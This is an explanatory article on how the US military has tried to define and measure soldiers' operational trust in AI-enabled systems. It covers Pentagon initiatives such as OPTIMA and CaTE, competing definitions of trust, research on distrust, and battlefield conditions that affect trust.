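# Measuring Operational Trust in Military AI Systems

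## How the question of measuring soldiers' trust in AI arose

Operational trust in military AI is the trust that a service member or unit places in an AI-enabled system for a real mission, under the conditions in which they will use it. An AI-enabled system is any equipment or software that relies partly on a machine-learning model, from a drone's target recognition to a planning assistant. Trust here is a state of mind in which the user expects the system to serve their goals in a situation where they stand to lose something if it fails. This is a working definition, because armed forces and researchers have not agreed on a definition or a standard measure.

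Armed forces want to measure soldiers' trust in AI because it affects how soldiers use it. Those who trust a system too little leave it switched off, or recheck everything it produces and gain nothing from it, while those who trust it too much act on its mistakes. Most of the public record on the subject comes from the US Department of Defense, which took about ten years to move from a general worry that troops did not trust autonomous machines to programmes for quantifying that trust.

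### AI-enabled systems in military hands

At the end of 2026, military personnel encounter AI in several forms, including decision support, which is software that sorts or interprets information for a person who then decides. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on a November conference where Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, praised automated target recognition, in which a model picks out and labels objects in sensor data. Analysts used to spend days or months training themselves and one another for that work. Damchik was much less positive about software that does an intelligence analyst's whole job, saying that such automated analysis "doesn't exist today". He therefore trusted AI to recognize targets but not to do all of an analyst's work, though this is one official's view of one branch of one service.

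Chat assistants draft and summarise text on request. According to Tradewinds, the Pentagon's marketplace for AI products, a writing assistant called Acqbot spread through the Air Force and Army in 2024. It helps purchasing staff at each step from identifying a requirement to awarding the contract. Larger deals followed. GovCon Wire reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had received an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July that the Pentagon had contracts with four developers of frontier models. Agents, unlike assistants, carry out a chain of steps by themselves. In January 2026 the Secretary of War ordered a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management.

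Most of the drones and ground robots in the public record are experimental. In August 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory announced that AI had flown an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, using algorithms refined over millions of hours of simulation, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*. The Air Force was then asking for $5.8 billion over five years to build uncrewed aircraft that fight alongside crewed ones. In 2020, the Army took armed robotic vehicles to Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers in a crewed vehicle worked with them in live-fire gunnery. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, measured the crews' trust as well as their shooting.

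The harm from misplaced trust varies widely across these systems. A purchasing officer can reread a bad paragraph from Acqbot before sending it, but a crew beside an armed robot has only seconds to react and may be in its line of fire.

### Developmental and operational testing

The US military tests new equipment in two main ways. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers check that a system meets its specification. In operational testing, typical users try to carry out their mission with it in realistic conditions. For a target-recognition model, a developmental test might count how many armoured vehicles the model finds in a set of labelled images. An operational test would give the same model to ordinary analysts on a night shift, with cloud over the area and a commander waiting, and count how many vehicles the analysts reported correctly. The analysts' score can be worse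 than the model's, because they may overrule the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. To learn why, a tester needs some way to find out how much the analysts trusted the model.

Developers have often overlooked the user. *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, builds on a January 2021 workshop about operational testing of AI. Participants there complained that developers treat the human as an afterthought or, worse, as a limit on the machine's performance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, included trust in testing, but largely as a means of winning "end-user buy-in", which a tester could achieve even for a bad system through good salesmanship.

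### The Defense Science Board's concern

The Pentagon became concerned with trust as an explanation for why the services were wasting autonomous technology. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, found that the services made poor use of functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, navigation between waypoints, and return to base after a lost radio link. Part of the reason was that the military had rushed drones and robots into the wars of the preceding years before working out how to use them, and troops often first learned to operate them in combat. Commanders did not understand the trade-offs of adding autonomy to a mission, and operators struggled with badly designed controls. The Board described both problems as a lack of trust that the autonomous functions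 "will operate as intended in all situations".

In the rush to field autonomous systems, the military had also bypassed the formal test process, which might have produced evidence for trusting them more or less. The Board asked for new techniques of developmental and operational testing, including training that would "explicitly build trust" in autonomous systems. It worded the recommendation as a call for more trust and did not specify how anyone would know when troops had enough.

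A study of military drone operators, presented in 2015 slides released by the defence-industry association NDIA, came closer to something researchers could count. Its working definition of trust was "adoption of and reliance on the system", meaning that the operator is willing to use the system at all and to rely on it for tasks on which the mission depends. Observers can check for trust defined this way, but the definition makes trust nearly the same thing as use.

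The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) still called trust "core" to wider adoption, but it now treated both too much and too little trust as failures, since either leads people to misapply a system. It called trust multidimensional and expanded the group of people who need it to include designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the public, as well as the person who decides to send a system on a mission.

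The study gave several reasons why people find it hard to judge such machines. A machine may sense things that its human teammates cannot, and may reach its answer in a way no person would. It may be unable to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. People and machine may also be pursuing different goals. The Board's example was a type of airliner accident from the 1990s, in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around. Unlike warehouse robots, military systems also face an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

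Systems that learn also made testing harder. Their initial verification doesn't cover how they later change with experience, so the Defense Science Board wanted developmental and operational testing to run continuously through a system's life instead of in separate stages. Operators would use test methods in their routine training. By the same reasoning, if a machine keeps changing, a measurement of its users' trust on the day it enters service soon goes out of date.

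### First attempts to quantify trust

In 2022 the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering began an initiative called Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA). It opened in June with a two-day summit at Purdue University, where mixed teams of academics, investors and defence staff worked on a roadmap for quantifying trust in autonomous technology, according to the Pentagon's National Security Innovation Network (NSIN, 2022). Purdue University's *Purdue ICON hosts Summit on Trusted Autonomy with DoD* reported that more than 120 experts attended. Shreyas Sundaram, an engineer and one of the organisers, said that a user's statement of trust was not enough and that "we need to have numbers associated with it."

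NSIN's agenda, *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology* (2022), split the work into three problems. Participants were to find metrics for how people perceive and trust autonomous systems, for how trustworthy the systems are, and for "bidirectional trust", which runs both ways between the people and the machines in a team. The division was sensible because a measure of users' trust doesn't show how trustworthy the machine is, and anyone who wants to compare the two has to measure them separately.

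Some of the language around OPTIMA was looser. The Aerospace Corporation's *Using Human Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy* (2023) described trust as "a battlefield asset that is measurable, auditable", and Purdue's account described the initiative as delivering trusted autonomy "as a product". *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written at the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, had already argued that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI as if it were a single thing. The Naval Postgraduate School's *T&E of AI and Autonomy* quotes Tate's stronger claim that it is "simply wrong" to believe that design choices and testing can build any important kind of trust into a system. Each kind, in Tate's view, takes further deliberate action. If Tate is right, a contractor can deliver a system that deserves trust, but someone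 must still find out whether soldiers trust it.

Work on metrics was still at an early stage a year after the summit. *Designing for Trust*, a conference paper published in July 2023, outlined a human-centred method for beginning to identify metrics of operational trust.

### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

On 29 August 2023, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* reported that within weeks the research office would begin sponsoring a pilot coordinated by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The pilot, called the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), takes its name from the idea that trust in a system should match how trustworthy it is for each task and condition. Paul Nielsen, the institute's director, had co-chaired the Defense Science Board's 2016 study.

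In April 2024, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* described CaTE, a multiyear project that would work with all the military branches. CaTE was to develop standards, methods and processes for providing evidence that a system is safe and reliable, as well as measures for determining calibrated levels of trust. Kimberly Sablon, principal director for trusted AI and autonomy at the Defense Department's research office, promised human-in-the-loop case studies in settings that mix real exercises with simulation.

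In the same announcement, the university stated that there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems". It had an interest in saying so, since its institute had just taken on the job of writing them. The claim covers only agreed standards for calibrated trust, so many measures could already have existed without agreement on any of them.

CaTE's purpose has also been described in more than one way. In a keynote, Sablon (2025) presented it as a "system engineering approach to developing trust". Developing trust is different from measuring it, and a body that does both could come to treat a rising trust score as success even when the trust is unwarranted.

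### The open call for measures of user trust

A second part of the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and AI Office, asked industry for help measuring trust. It issued an open call on 6 June, apparently in 2023, with replies due by 3 July. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that the office wanted one or more vendors to "develop and validate tests and metrics" for user trust. Companies would first submit a two-page paper, and those with the best papers would pitch their ideas to contracting officers, who could quickly award contracts for prototypes and perhaps later for production.

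The call, which DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* quoted at length, is a fair list of what the Pentagon did not know. The office asked how trust breaks down into dimensions. A user may be confident that a system is accurate or may only hope that it will work, and the two can look alike to an observer. The office also asked whether understanding how a system functions contributes to a user's trust, and whether distrust is the low end of the trust scale or a separate thing. The answer to that last question affects how a questionnaire should be written, because if the two are separate, a soldier can value a system and be wary of it at once, and a single score would hide that.

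In its last question, the office sought a test that would describe and predict users' psychological states and behaviour. The test also had to supply data for judging whether a user's trust "is justified given the evidence", and whether users trust the system so much that they no longer exercise meaningful judgment and control. A questionnaire alone cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on the system's performance as well as the user's beliefs. The office also wanted to monitor users' trust continuously during operations, which rules out methods that require a long session in a quiet room.

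The call does not seem to have led to a publicly announced award or product, though a small prototype agreement could easily have gone unannounced. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) does offer the military services a purchase agreement that covers operational testing and "Human Factors/User Acceptance" testing. This is close to what the call described, but acceptance testing shows whether people will use a system, and the call also covered whether their trust in it was justified.

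### Was the problem unexamined?

Jaret Riddick, the Pentagon's principal director for autonomy and the official behind OPTIMA, indicated in 2022 that researchers had already studied the problem, despite the call for basic tools and the statement that no standards existed. He told a local newspaper that the summit's acronym, START, "doesn’t imply that we’re starting in an area where there’s nothing". Purdue University reprinted his remarks.

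The literature supports Riddick. The reference list of *Designing for Trust* goes back to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir on trust between humans and machines. It also includes John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation, and a conference paper from the same year by Nicole Blatt that already had "Operational Trust" in its title. In 2014, engineers at Raytheon, a weapons manufacturer, wrote a technical report on building and measuring trust in autonomous systems. The Air Force had helped fund such research since at least the 1990s, including the work that produced a 1998 questionnaire researchers still use.

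Researchers had also worked with soldiers and weapons. *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues, 2022) presented a 58-page toolkit of measures a year before CaTE existed. Several of the same researchers had worked on the Fort Carson experiment, where Brewer and colleagues applied trust metrics to crews firing live ammunition.

The field lacked validated measures of trust for experienced troops using lethal systems on real missions. A validated measure is one that has been shown to capture trust rather than something related, such as liking or familiarity. *Trusted Partners*, published by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, had called for research on trust under operational conditions. Early on, CaTE had an Army laboratory develop standards for measuring trust in AI-enabled armaments, including a survey for soldiers.

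Each part of that gap has a different cause. Experienced troops are few and busy, and they judge a new machine using years of experience with other equipment that student volunteers lack. With lethal systems, researchers cannot ethically stage the failures that would show whether a user's trust was misplaced, except in simulation or with heavy safeguards. Real missions are the hardest to study because soldiers cannot stop fighting to fill out a questionnaire. The research at Fort Carson came close, with Army crews and live rounds, but it took place on a training range without enemy fire.

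## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Validating a measure of trust requires first deciding what counts as trust, which people often confuse with trustworthiness or reliance. Trust is a state of mind in the person who uses a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, how far it deserves trust for a given task under given conditions. Reliance is behaviour in which the person acts on the system's output or actions. An analyst might trust a target-recognition model that performs badly at night, or act on its labels only because there is no time to check them. Counting how often the analyst accepted the labels would measure reliance, but one could only guess from it at the analyst's trust or the model's trustworthiness.

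### Three definitions of trust

Two definitions dominate research on trust in AI, and the older one concerns people who work together in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other to do something important for them, and is willing to be vulnerable even if they cannot monitor or control the other. Trust differs from prediction because being vulnerable means having something to lose. An operator may know exactly when a sensor will fail and refuse to depend on it for that reason.

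The second definition covers machines as well as people. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They placed it in a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, while the willingness that Mayer and colleagues described is an intention, one step later. Lee and See warned that calling an intention or a behaviour "trust" confuses the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence and other influences on what people do.

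*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) was written for people who test military equipment. It defines trust as a state that a person brings about by giving someone or something power over some of their goals, in the belief that they could not have achieved those goals better alone. This ties trust closely to delegation, but oddly excludes some cases of it. For example, a commander might hand route planning to software because the staff are busy, while thinking that the staff would plan better routes. By this definition, the commander does not trust the software, unless "better" includes saving the staff's time.

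The choice of definition changes what a tester has to record. For a system that classifies approaching aircraft as hostile or not for an air-defence crew, the measures would differ roughly as follows.

| Definition | What trust is | What a tester would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | A willingness to be exposed | Whether crew members say they would let the system identify aircraft without checking its work |
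| Lee and See | An attitude | How far crew members expect the system to help them when a wrong identification could kill someone |
| Razin and Alexander | A handover of power over a goal | Which tasks crew members hand over by choice, and whether they think they could do each one better themselves |

Mayer and colleagues thought that willingness to take a risk would be the hardest part of their model to measure, because it differs so little from actually taking the risk. They wanted to measure it with a survey, and to measure separately what the person thinks of the other party, how risky the situation seems and what the person then does. Repeatedly checking up on the other party counts as a sign that the person is not taking the risk.

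In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tried to reconcile the two older definitions. They proposed that people form an attitude about how trustworthy a system is, weigh it against the risk they see in doing without the system, and then decide whether to trust it. A driver may consider a navigation system trustworthy but still take the usual road because it seems safer that morning. They call the driver's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the decision.

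The reconciliation doesn't quite match Mayer and colleagues' model, in which a person already has some level of trust, compares it with the perceived risk, and acts if the trust is greater. Wisniewski and colleagues treat trust as the result of that comparison. They therefore hold that a survey question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures perceived trustworthiness, not trust, while for Lee and See the answer would measure trust itself. Testers can avoid this dispute by separately recording and labelling the user's expectation, the risk the user sees and the user's choice. The working definition of operational trust follows Lee and See because an attitude can exist before any decision, so a tester can compare the two.

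### What makes a system trustworthy

According to Razin and Alexander, a system's trustworthiness depends on the user's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. In their example, a system performs a function with 93 per cent accuracy, but the function is not the one the operator needs or thinks it is performing. Such a system is unsuitable for that operator's task despite its accuracy. To measure trustworthiness, they would have testers check whether the system can fulfil the goals of its designer, operator and commander when deployed correctly, and whether its intended operators can deploy it correctly. A weapon that only its engineers can set up properly would fail the second test.

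Wisniewski and colleagues made the idea more mathematical by representing a system's actual trustworthiness as a probability distribution over the outcomes of using it, from large gains to large losses. A second distribution, which they call actual risk, covers the outcomes of not using it. The right decision depends on comparing the two. In one of their examples, a driver who has allowed enough time for the usual commute should ignore an outdated navigation system that suggests a detour which may already be full of traffic. In another, a crash has blocked every lane, and the driver should follow the way round offered by a modern system that forecasts traffic.

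A tester cannot tell whether soldiers should use a system by studying the system alone, because the answer also depends on how well they do without it. Suppose that a model helps analysts find 80 of every 100 vehicles in a set of images. Tired analysts who find 60 without it should probably use it, provided that it doesn't also produce many false alarms, but fresh analysts who find 95 without it should not.

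Users never see these distributions directly. They judge the system from their own experience, what others have told them and what the display shows, so the trustworthiness they perceive can differ from the system's actual trustworthiness. Even an accurate judgement of the system can lead to a bad decision. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who rates the navigation system correctly but underrates their own sense of direction, and so follows the system when they should not.

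### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

Lee and See observed that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. They also stressed that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. In many military situations, how much people rely on a system does not match how much they trust it.

A soldier who distrusts a system but is ordered to use it will appear in the usage log as a regular user. Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives or when someone else controls the outcome. In their main example, a powerful manager will punish any colleague who lets an employee down, so the employee can cooperate at little risk. The soldier is worse off than the employee, because the order removes the choice but not the danger. The soldier does not trust the system under any of the three definitions. The soldier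 does not expect it to help and is not willing to be exposed, and the commander, not the soldier, handed over the power. A tester would have to look for distrust in behavior the order does not dictate, such as how often the soldier double-checks the output or keeps a hand near the override.

Overload can have a similar effect. An analyst with too many images to examine may accept a model's labels unchecked without having a view on whether they are good. Razin and Alexander, drawing on a 2014 thesis by Tove Helldin, point out that explanations of how a system reached its answer can make this worse. The extra information adds to the operator's workload, until they depend on the system because they cannot cope otherwise. Explanations meant to help people judge the system may therefore make them accept more of its output while leaving them less able to judge it. Lightening the analyst's workload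 could help identify the cause. If the analyst starts checking labels again, lack of time probably explained the acceptance. If not, trust becomes a likelier explanation, though it could also be habit.

Trust can also exist without reliance. An air-defence crew may have great faith in its equipment but face no attack during a whole deployment. Mayer and colleagues stated that a person takes a risk only by acting on trust. Lee and See described operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A measure based on adoption and use, like the definition in the 2015 slides on drone operators, would record little or no trust for any of these people.

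The hardest case comes from experiments that Razin and Alexander report. In simulated but believable emergencies, people let robots guide them out of buildings after watching those robots make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death. Razin and Alexander cite this as evidence that trust, once established, can survive obviously untrustworthy behaviour. Later in the same article, they use it to show that people under stress will follow a robot even when they do not trust it or think it competent.

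Both readings fit the behaviour, but they would call for different remedies. If people still trusted the robot, they needed to learn from its mistakes. If they had stopped trusting it, they may have followed it because they saw no better option, or because they assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there for a reason. Researchers cannot tell which reading is right just by watching where people walk. They would also have to ask people what they expected of the robot, preferably before the alarm as well as after it, and vary whether a clearly marked exit was available.

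### Capability, integrity and benevolence

Razin and Alexander see researchers converging on three main types of trust. Capability-based trust is the expectation that the system can competently do what the user wants. Structural trust, or integrity, is the expectation that it will follow laws, norms and ethics that match the user's values. Affective trust, or benevolence, is the expectation that it supports the user's particular goal, and sometimes the user's well-being in general. Mayer and colleagues had a nearly identical list of ability, integrity and benevolence, but they treated these as qualities one person perceives in another that lead to trust, not as trust itself.

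Capability applies easily to machines, but it is less clear whether the other two types do. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They wrote that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. If a target-recognition model, like the weather, has no volition, it makes no sense to ask whether the model is honest or means well.

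Lee and See accepted that automation has no intentions and that features such as loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, but they argued that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. They described the grounds for trusting automation as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

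Some of the experiments they reviewed suggest that people do treat machines differently. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had participants run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others believed another operator would take over, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' sense of how others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not whether they delegated to the machine. Trust was more closely linked to delegation when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. Trust in machines therefore seems to be real and to influence behaviour, but it lacks some of the concern people have for one another's good opinion.

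For a military system, integrity makes most sense as whether the system follows its rules, for example whether a drone will stay inside the area its operators have set and keep to its limits when it loses its radio link. Benevolence concerns whose goals the designers served. A ground robot's route planner might minimise the time to the objective and ignore the danger to infantry walking beside it. Those soldiers could rate the robot's capability highly and still have good reason to distrust its purpose. Asking them whether the robot "cares" about them would be a poor way to measure that distrust, because some would answer about the designers and others would reject the question as silly.

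CSET defined trust in human-machine teams as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks. This definition covers only capability. Trust in this sense is easier to measure than the wider notion, but the definition would exclude the infantry's complaint about the route planner.

### The case for a typology

Disagreements of this kind occur throughout the literature. Razin and Alexander cite David Gefen's count of more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology, and a review by Razin and Karen Feigh that found over 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Neither figure shows how many of the entries differ in substance. Razin and Alexander also cite a finding that nearly 14 per cent of 322,000 papers on AI include a trust-related keyword. There are more than a dozen such keywords, and some researchers use them interchangeably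 while others distinguish carefully between them.

McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, argued that researchers should agree on a list of types of trust instead of looking for one definition. Part of the problem is that the word has so many meanings. In three large English dictionaries, "trust" had an average of 17 definitions, compared with fewer than five for "cooperation", "confidence" and "predictable". An experiment also needs only one kind of trust, so each researcher defined the kind that suited the experiment and defended it with statistics, which made results hard to compare. McKnight and Chervany searched a business database and found only two studies that pooled earlier findings about trust. They also worried that practical advice could fail, because a remedy that raises one kind of trust may do nothing for another.

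A review of 65 articles and books that defined trust sorted the definitions into four types. Disposition to trust is a general tendency to depend on others, which a recruit brings from civilian life. Institution-based trust is the belief that rules, guarantees and normal conditions make success likely, as when a pilot assumes that no aircraft flies without passing inspection. Trusting beliefs concern the qualities of a particular person or thing. Trusting intention is the willingness to depend on that person or thing.

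In the definitions that named specific qualities, benevolence made up 39 per cent of all mentions, integrity 27 per cent, competence 20 per cent and predictability 6 per cent. A definition based on capability, such as CSET's, therefore covers only about a quarter of these mentions. Most of the writers were writing about people, however, so a narrower definition may still be right for machines.

The typology is useful for military testing because testers who use it must specify what they have measured. A commander learns more from a report that operators have strong trusting beliefs about a drone's navigation, but little intention to depend on it at night, than from a report that they trust it moderately. The typology does not end the disagreement, however. It puts attitudes and beliefs together under trusting beliefs, whereas Lee and See carefully separated them, and it does not show which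 type matters most for a given mission.

### Who or what is trusted

A soldier who says "I trust it" may mean the model, the whole system around it, the company that made it or the command that issued it. Mayer and colleagues argued that the question "Do you trust them?" must also specify "to do what?" For automation, Lee and See added that it matters which part the user trusts, which may be the whole system, one of its functions or a single mode. For example, a drone pilot could trust the automatic take-off but not the landing.

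Trust at one level does not reliably predict trust at another. Lee and See cite research on people in which general trust was not reliably related to trust in specific individuals. Employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether it seemed supportive and just. By analogy, testers should not assume that soldiers who trust the Army will trust the software it buys.

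In *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, written at the Alan Turing Institute in London for a NATO meeting, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne question whether soldiers can trust a machine. They start from the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trusting people, who can betray us, and relying on objects, which can only disappoint us. They argue that a parachutist relies on the parachute and trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. This is their reply to the objection that a parachute's failure to open, which is lethal, feels like a betrayal. They use "reliance" to mean depending on an object, while Lee and See use it for the act of using automation, so readers have to check which sense a writer intends.

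On this view, talk of trusting "the AI" hides the people who collected its data, trained it, tested it and keep it running. This is a good point, but soldiers seldom meet the engineers who trained a model, and much of their attitude comes from watching the machine work. A tester who asks about both the machine and the people behind it can identify attitudes formed this way as well as doubts about who maintains it.

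The distinction matters in practice because each kind of doubt needs a different response. Engineers can retrain a model that mislabels trucks. If the model is sound but its radio link keeps dropping, the system needs better hardware. Doubts about the maker may concern whether it reported test results honestly or what its next software update will do. Doubts about the command may concern whether it tested the equipment properly or is sending it on missions it was never suited for.

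The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed that an institution can distrust a supplier without objecting to its product's output. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label applies to the supplier and could hold even if all of Claude's answers were correct, so a survey about answer quality could not detect the concern. The designation followed a quarrel over terms of use, so distrust may not have been the only motive.

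### Is distrust a separate thing?

The Chief Digital and AI Office asked industry whether distrust is the low end of trust or something separate, a question researchers had disputed for about 40 years. Researchers also use the word in different senses. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a system can do, and Wisniewski and colleagues use it for a decision against trusting. In the dispute over whether distrust is separate, it means an active expectation of harm or failure, which is more than an absence of trust.

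Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, set out the arguments for and against treating distrust as separate from trust, rather than as its opposite. Those who separate them say that trust is calm and hopeful while distrust involves fear and suspicion, and that brain-imaging studies link them to different regions. They add that trust encourages people to take a risk when they are uncertain, while distrust makes them protect themselves, and that both can exist in one relationship, as between Stalin and Roosevelt in the Second World War. McKnight and Chervany (2001), in *Trust and distrust definitions*, accordingly gave distrust its own set of measurable types, and *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (2023) calls it "somewhat simplistic" to treat distrust as the opposite of trust.

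Opponents, notably the management scholar David Schoorman and his colleagues, reply that measuring both trust and distrust adds little if they are opposites. They also say that researchers who claim to measure distrust have only reversed the wording of questions about trust. Schoorman was one of the three scholars who in 1995 defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of the question for AI. In the study, 1,485 people in the United States watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one perform well and the other fail, for example by giving absurd answers or seeming not to slow for a pedestrian. After each video, they filled in the most commonly used questionnaire for measuring trust in AI, which has seven items about trust and five about distrust. The researchers then used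 factor analysis to check whether the answers varied together as if they came from one underlying attitude or two.

A model that treated trust and distrust as two separate attitudes fitted the data better than one that treated them as a single attitude. One fit index, where a good score is at least 0.95, rose from 0.887 to 0.952. An error index, where a good score is below 0.06, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, which is still poor. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, whereas the questionnaire's original developers had found about −0.95, which would make them nearly perfect opposites. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations should have been about the same size.

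Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions may explain part of this result. The distrust items are the negative ones, and people misread negative items or answer them carelessly. Scharowski and Perrig cite research in which careless answers from a tenth of respondents were enough to distort the number of attitudes that factor analysis appears to find. People with no strong opinion may also mildly agree with both trust and distrust items. Researchers who found the same pattern in a usability questionnaire recommended treating the questionnaire as a measure of one thing, because they had no theory of a separate "unusability". Scharowski and colleagues reply that there is such a theory for distrust.

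The study's design also limits what it can show about mixed feelings. Each video featured an AI that either worked well or failed, so nobody rated one that was good at some tasks and bad at others. A single trust scale could capture the usual examples of trust and distrust existing together if the researcher asked about each task separately. Scharowski and colleagues, for instance, imagine someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references.

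A better reason to keep two scores is that ignorance and mixed experience can produce the same combined score. The questionnaire's answers run from 1 to 7. A recruit who has never seen a certain drone might answer 2 to every trust and distrust item. A veteran who values the drone's camera but has watched it crash might average 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items. If a tester reverses the distrust answers and averages all 12 items, as many researchers do, both soldiers score about 3.7. But the recruit needs practice with the drone, and the veteran needs evidence that engineers have fixed the fault. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two averages separately, which requires no extra questions. Separate questions about the camera and the flight controls would reveal the veteran's problem more directly.

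## What makes trust operational

Soldiers who fill in a trust questionnaire after a demonstration are rating a system they saw in good weather with a technician standing by. They may trust the same system much more or much less on a mission. "Operational" is meant to mark that difference, but the word has several other meanings in this field. The operational level of war is the level of whole campaigns, between single battles and national strategy. Researchers also "operationalize" an idea when they choose something observable to stand for it, as the 2015 study of drone operators did by defining trust as adoption and reliance. "Operational trust" could therefore mean trust recorded in an operational test, a campaign planner's trust, or whatever a researcher has chosen to measure as trust.

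### The working definition

The working definition of operational trust ties it to a real mission and the conditions in which people will use the system. A measure of it must therefore specify who holds the trust, what they want the system to do, and in what circumstances. For example, "the platoon trusts the drone" is too vague to check, but a tester can compare "the platoon's operators expect this drone, with its current software, to find vehicles at night while the enemy jams its radio" with the drone's performance in those conditions.

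A score from a laboratory or training range is evidence of operational trust only to the extent that conditions there resemble those of the mission. Some conditions of war change how much people trust a system. Others change how much trust the system deserves, or weaken the link between what people believe and what they do.

### Danger, haste and lost contact

Operators risk little in a demonstration. Pearson et al. (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a simulated military convoy while an automated tool and a human adviser gave them conflicting advice. Participants trusted the human more when they perceived more risk, and trusted the automation less when their workload was heavier. Trials with low stakes and light workloads may therefore overstate how much operators would trust automation relative to human advice in combat. The experiment can't show how large this effect would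 be with real lives at risk.

Lethal systems also expose different people to different losses. A gunner under drone attack may die if the system fails. An analyst who proposes targets from a distant headquarters is physically safe but risks guilt, disgrace or prosecution, and the people most exposed to a mistake are strangers on the ground. A questionnaire item about "relying on the system when I am at risk" would therefore mean something different to the gunner and the analyst.

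As Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has argued that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and drone wingmen. But pilots know a simulated crash cannot hurt them, so the trust they build in a simulator may not last through their first real sortie.

Time pressure makes behaviour harder to interpret. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports an example that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells directed-energy weapons for use against drones, gave at an Air Force conference in September 2026. An officer facing a mass drone attack has seconds to choose between firing scarce interceptor missiles and depending on an energy weapon. Hiatt has a product to sell, but the example is realistic. The officer has no time to examine the system's reasoning, so any trust must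 already exist when the attack starts. The officer may also press the button because nothing else is available, as crews may do at any air-defence weapon, including the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Overload can lower trust while increasing reliance, so a tester who records only button presses could report that trust is rising when it is falling.

When jamming or terrain cuts the radio link to a drone, its operators can no longer watch or correct it, so they have to trust it to behave properly, for example by staying inside its assigned area and holding fire. Frequent checks and overrides, which testers often treat as signs of distrust, are impossible without a link, so their absence from the log is not evidence of trust. Testers could learn more by asking operators before launch which tasks they would leave to the drone if they lost contact, and which they would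 leave to it with a working link. Planning software has a similar problem that is harder to notice. Its map can look the same when the reports behind it are six hours old, and users who don't realize this will trust it for the wrong reasons.

### Deception and orders

An enemy who studies a system can make its past record a poor guide to its future performance. A target-recognition model might find 90 of 100 vehicles in a test and far fewer after the enemy changes its camouflage. The level of trust justified by the test would then be too high, although neither the operators nor the software had changed. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) expected autonomous systems to be difficult to verify and noted that military robots may have to work in hostile, complex situations.

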